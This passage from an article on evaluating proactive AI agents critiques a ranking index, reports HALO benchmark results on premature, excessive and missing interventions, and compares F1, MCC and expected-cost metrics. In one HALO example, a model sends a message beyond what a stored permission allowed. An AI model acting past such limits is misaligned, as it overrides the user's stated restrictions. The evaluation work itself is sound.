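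| 0.10 and 0.19 | 0.86 | 0.29 |

An appendix to the paper adds a fully fine-tuned model with the highest action consistency on the customer-service dialogues. Adding it should change the rescaled consistency of nearly every other model, but their published PRIs stay the same to four decimal places. The new model's PRI therefore isn't on the same scale as the others.

The index also favours agents that act more, because a higher ready action rate raises the timing index whether or not the actions are right. On the mortgage dialogues, the version trained on the rubric has the highest fault trigger rate and the second-lowest action consistency in its group. It still has a higher PRI than GPT-5.1 with reasoning (0.560 against 0.505), mainly because it leads on proactive timing and ready action rate.

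Ding and colleagues describe PRI as a relative ranking, advise caution in comparing groups, and publish the raw metrics beside it. They also defend rewarding activity, because an agent may have almost no faults only because it never tries. If each metric were rescaled between fixed points, such as the scores of an agent that always acts and one that never does, an agent's PRI would not depend on the other agents in the table.

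### HALO: verdicts with reasons

The human judges in HALO, which Pei and colleagues published in October 2026, also record what was wrong with each response they reject. Its 400 scenarios are set in the lives of 50 fictional people and cover ten areas, such as travel, health and personal finance. Each scenario develops over four to six events and involves one of four kinds of need:

- Dependency: something that a future activity requires is missing.
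- Blockage: an activity has started and can't continue.
- Risk: something bad could happen but hasn't yet.
- Opportunity: the person could gain something but loses nothing by not acting.

A language model wrote the scenarios, and two human reviewers checked each one. Both reviewers agreed to keep 214, a third reviewer approved another 75, and the remaining 111 went back for revision. The agent can search email, calendar, chat, contacts, a wallet, a database and text files. It then takes one action or none. Every scenario includes points where stepping in would be too early and points where it would be too late.

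The researchers took two responses from each of ten models in each scenario, 8,000 in total. Twenty annotators confirmed each action's level, from observing (L0) to executing (L3), and decided whether the response was acceptable. If they rejected an intervention, they also marked its timing as premature, belated or appropriate, and its intensity as insufficient, excessive or appropriate. They labelled a rejected response as inaction if the model had stayed silent.

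The table shows six of the models. The last column is an F1 score calculated from the published rates, with rejected interventions counted as false alarms and inaction as misses.

| Model | Stayed silent | Inaction | Premature | Excessive | Acceptable | F1 (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 30.1% | 7.4% | 10.5% | 7.0% | 72.88% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 31.8% | 6.8% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 69.75% | 74.7% |
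| Grok 4.7 | 3.6% | 0.9% | 21.4% | 14.6% | 65.25% | 78.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.9% | 0.1% | 27.6% | 19.3% | 55.75% | 70.1% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.4% | 0% | 25.4% | 19.8% | 55.13% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.6% | 9.6% | 22.5% | 11.8% | 41.50% | 51.0% |

Grok is almost level with the best model on F1 and ahead of Claude, but on acceptability it is 7.6 points behind the best model and 4.5 behind Claude. The order changes because accepted silences make up 25% of Claude's responses and less than 3% of Grok's. With 800 responses per model, each acceptability score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so Grok is clearly behind Gemini 3.8 Flash, but its gap to Claude is borderline.

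Inaction rates alone would mislead in the same way. Qwen3.8-27B has no inaction errors because it stayed silent in only three of its 800 responses, yet annotators rejected 44.87% of the 800. Across all ten models, 2,188 of the 3,575 rejected responses (61.20%) were premature, excessive or both.

A model that intervenes more often than another can have higher or lower acceptability. At 623 shared decision points, Gemini 3.1 Pro's intervention rate was 28.89 percentage points higher than Gemini 3.8 Flash's. It gained 5.94 points of acceptability from more accepted interventions but lost 20.71 from fewer accepted silences, so its acceptability was 14.77 points lower. At 201 other shared decision points, Qwen3.8-27B's intervention rate was 27.36 percentage points higher than Qwen3.5-9B's, and its acceptability was 14.43 points higher. The models in each pair differ in other ways too, so these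 comparisons don't isolate the effect of intervening more.

Labeling timing and intensity separately also helps identify different fixes. Among rejected interventions with appropriate timing, 52.81% of the reminders offered too little help, while 76.28% of the executed actions did too much. In one family scenario, the stored permission allowed the agent to send only the words "kitchen sneakers". Qwen3.8-27B sent only those words, and the annotator accepted the message. Claude Opus 5.5 had read the same restriction but added a name, a place and a request for Saturday morning, which the annotator marked as excessive. A score that counted interventions or tool names would be the same for both responses.

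Reminders were acceptable more often when the agent had read a relevant record or file (59.0% against 40.8%). The gap narrows to 9.25 points in comparisons at the same decision point that also adjust for differences between models. Because agents chose when to look things up, this association doesn't establish that reading the records or files made reminders more acceptable.

Pei and colleagues also trained judges to reproduce the annotations, and a single score would have been misleading here. Training raised a 9-billion-parameter judge's accuracy on acceptability from 48.50% to 56.00%, but the share of responses for which it got the verdict, timing and intensity all right fell from 33.75% to 22.75%. Even on acceptability, a judge that accepted every response would do about as well as the trained one, because people accepted 55.3% of all responses.

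Only one person judged each response in HALO, so we can't tell how often annotators would disagree, and the annotators had similar backgrounds. The scenarios are constructed, so the 61.20% partly reflects how many early decision points the designers included and isn't an estimate for daily life. Acceptability is also a single score, so a rejected but harmless reminder counts the same as a wrong payment, and a barely useful accepted response counts as much as an excellent one. The paper doesn't report how an agent that always stayed silent would have scored. Annotators accepted 74% of the silences that the models chose, but silence may be right less often at the points where the models spoke.

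### Other ways to summarise the counts

F-beta is a version of F1 that weights misses β² times as heavily as false alarms:

F-beta = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

With β = 2, agent A from the start of this section scores 71.4% and agent B 62.5%. With β = 0.5, the scores are reversed. The weighting is useful, but F-beta shares other faults of F1. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that when two systems' errors are equally serious in total, F-beta favours the system that makes more positive predictions. Suppose agent C meets 36 of the 40 needs and raises 20 false alarms. It makes 24 errors, as B does, but its F1 is 75% and B's is 66.7%.

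Balanced accuracy averages recall and the share of no-need points at which the agent stays silent. Agents that always act, never act or guess all score 50%. On the 2024 ProactiveBench counts, Qwen2-7B-Proactive scores 51.7% and Claude 3 Sonnet 48.3%, so neither is much different from guessing, despite the 35-point gap in F1. However, as Ferrer points out, the weight balanced accuracy gives a miss relative to a false alarm depends on the base rate. A miss counts as much as four false alarms when 20% of points are needs, but as much as 49 when 2% are, a ratio few users would accept.

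The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) uses all four counts:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) runs from −1 to 1, and random guessing scores about 0. *A critical analysis of metrics used for measuring progress in artificial intelligence* (2020) reports that some researchers consider it one of the most informative metrics for unbalanced data. But *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (2024) objects that it treats false positives and false negatives equally. *Does the evaluation stand up to evaluation?* (2023) shows that no set of costs and benefits leads to the same ranking as MCC in every case, so MCC will put some pairs of agents in the wrong order whatever a user's priorities are.

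Expected cost avoids this problem by starting from the priorities. It weights each error accordingly and averages the weighted errors over all decision points. Ferrer divides this average by the expected cost of always acting or never acting, whichever is lower. A result above 1 means that the user would be better off with that constant policy. Both Ferrer and *Good practices for evaluation of machine learning systems* (2024) recommend expected cost over F-beta and MCC.

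| | Agent A | Agent B | Agent C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs met / false alarms | 30 / 20 | 24 / 8 | 36 / 20 |
| F1 | 66.7% | 66.7% | 75.0% |
| Balanced accuracy | 81.3% | 77.5% | 88.8% |
| MCC | 0.58 | 0.60 | 0.69 |
| Relative cost, all errors equal | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Relative cost, a miss counts three times | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Relative cost, a false alarm counts three times | 1.75 | 1.00 | 1.60 |

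F1, balanced accuracy and MCC all rank agent C first. But for a user who minds false alarms three times as much as misses, B is the best of the three agents, and even B is no better than an agent that never acts.

Expected cost can also cover more than two actions and more than two kinds of error, so a tester could assign separate costs to a needless question, a late reminder and a wrong payment. The tester can also replace the test's base rate with the one expected in use. Someone still has to choose the costs, but other scores also have costs built in, which nobody has chosen.

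### The case for a single number

Sometimes people need a single score. A team with forty versions of a model has to decide which to release, and reinforcement learning needs one reward for each response. Several scores often don't settle which agent is better. In HALO, for example, Gemini 3.8 Flash has lower rates of premature and excessive action than Claude Opus 5.5 but a higher rate of failing to act.

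Publishing many figures also lets researchers emphasise whichever one favours their system. If they compare two equally good agents on ten independent metrics, they have a 40% chance (1 − 0.95¹⁰) of finding at least one difference significant at the 5% level. Choosing a main metric in advance protects against this.

These are good reasons to have a main score, but it doesn't have to be F1. An expected loss with weights fixed before the test can rank agents just as well, and if the four counts are reported beside it, readers with other priorities can recompute it with their own weights. In their survey, Tang and colleagues argue against a single leaderboard for all proactive agents, because risks, time scales and forms of feedback differ too much between, say, a coding assistant and a health service. They suggest keeping a common format but comparing agents within each setting.

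### A minimal report

Tang and colleagues want every evaluation to give the base rate before anything else, along with false interventions per hour. Taken together with the problems above, a minimal report would include:

- how the test sets its decision points, how many there are, how many hours and separate scenarios they cover, and the base rate;
- the numbers of true positives, false alarms, misses and correct silences;
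- the cost relative to the better constant policy, with the weights stated;
- the shares of interventions that came too early and too late, and the median delay;
- the share of needed tool calls with the right tool and fully correct arguments;
- a separate count of unauthorised or irreversible actions, including failed attempts;
- who or what set the labels, and how well they agree with people.

If the 200 decision points were spread over ten hours, agent A's figures on whether to step in would look like this. The brackets show approximate 95% confidence intervals, assuming the points are independent.

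| | Agent A | Always acts | Never acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 75% (60–86%) | 100% | 0% |
| Precision | 60% (46–72%) | 20% | – |
| False alarms / points without a need | 12.5% (8–19%) | 100% | 0% |
| False alarms per hour | 2.0 (1.2–3.1) | 16 | 0 |
| Relative cost, all errors equal | 0.75 (0.40–1.10) | 4.0 | 1.0 |
| Relative cost, a miss counts three times | 0.42 (0.15–0.68) | 1.3 | 1.0 |
| Relative cost, a false alarm counts three times | 1.75 (1.05–2.45) | 12 | 1.0 |

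A's F1 of 66.7% is twice the 33.3% of an agent that always acts. But if all errors are equally bad, 200 points aren't enough to show that A is better than an agent that never acts, because the interval for the ratio of A's errors to that agent's includes 1. A is clearly better than that agent if a miss counts three times as much as a false alarm, and clearly worse if the weights are reversed.

If the points come from only a few scenarios, these intervals are too narrow. The tester should then resample whole scenarios instead of single points, and run the agent several times.
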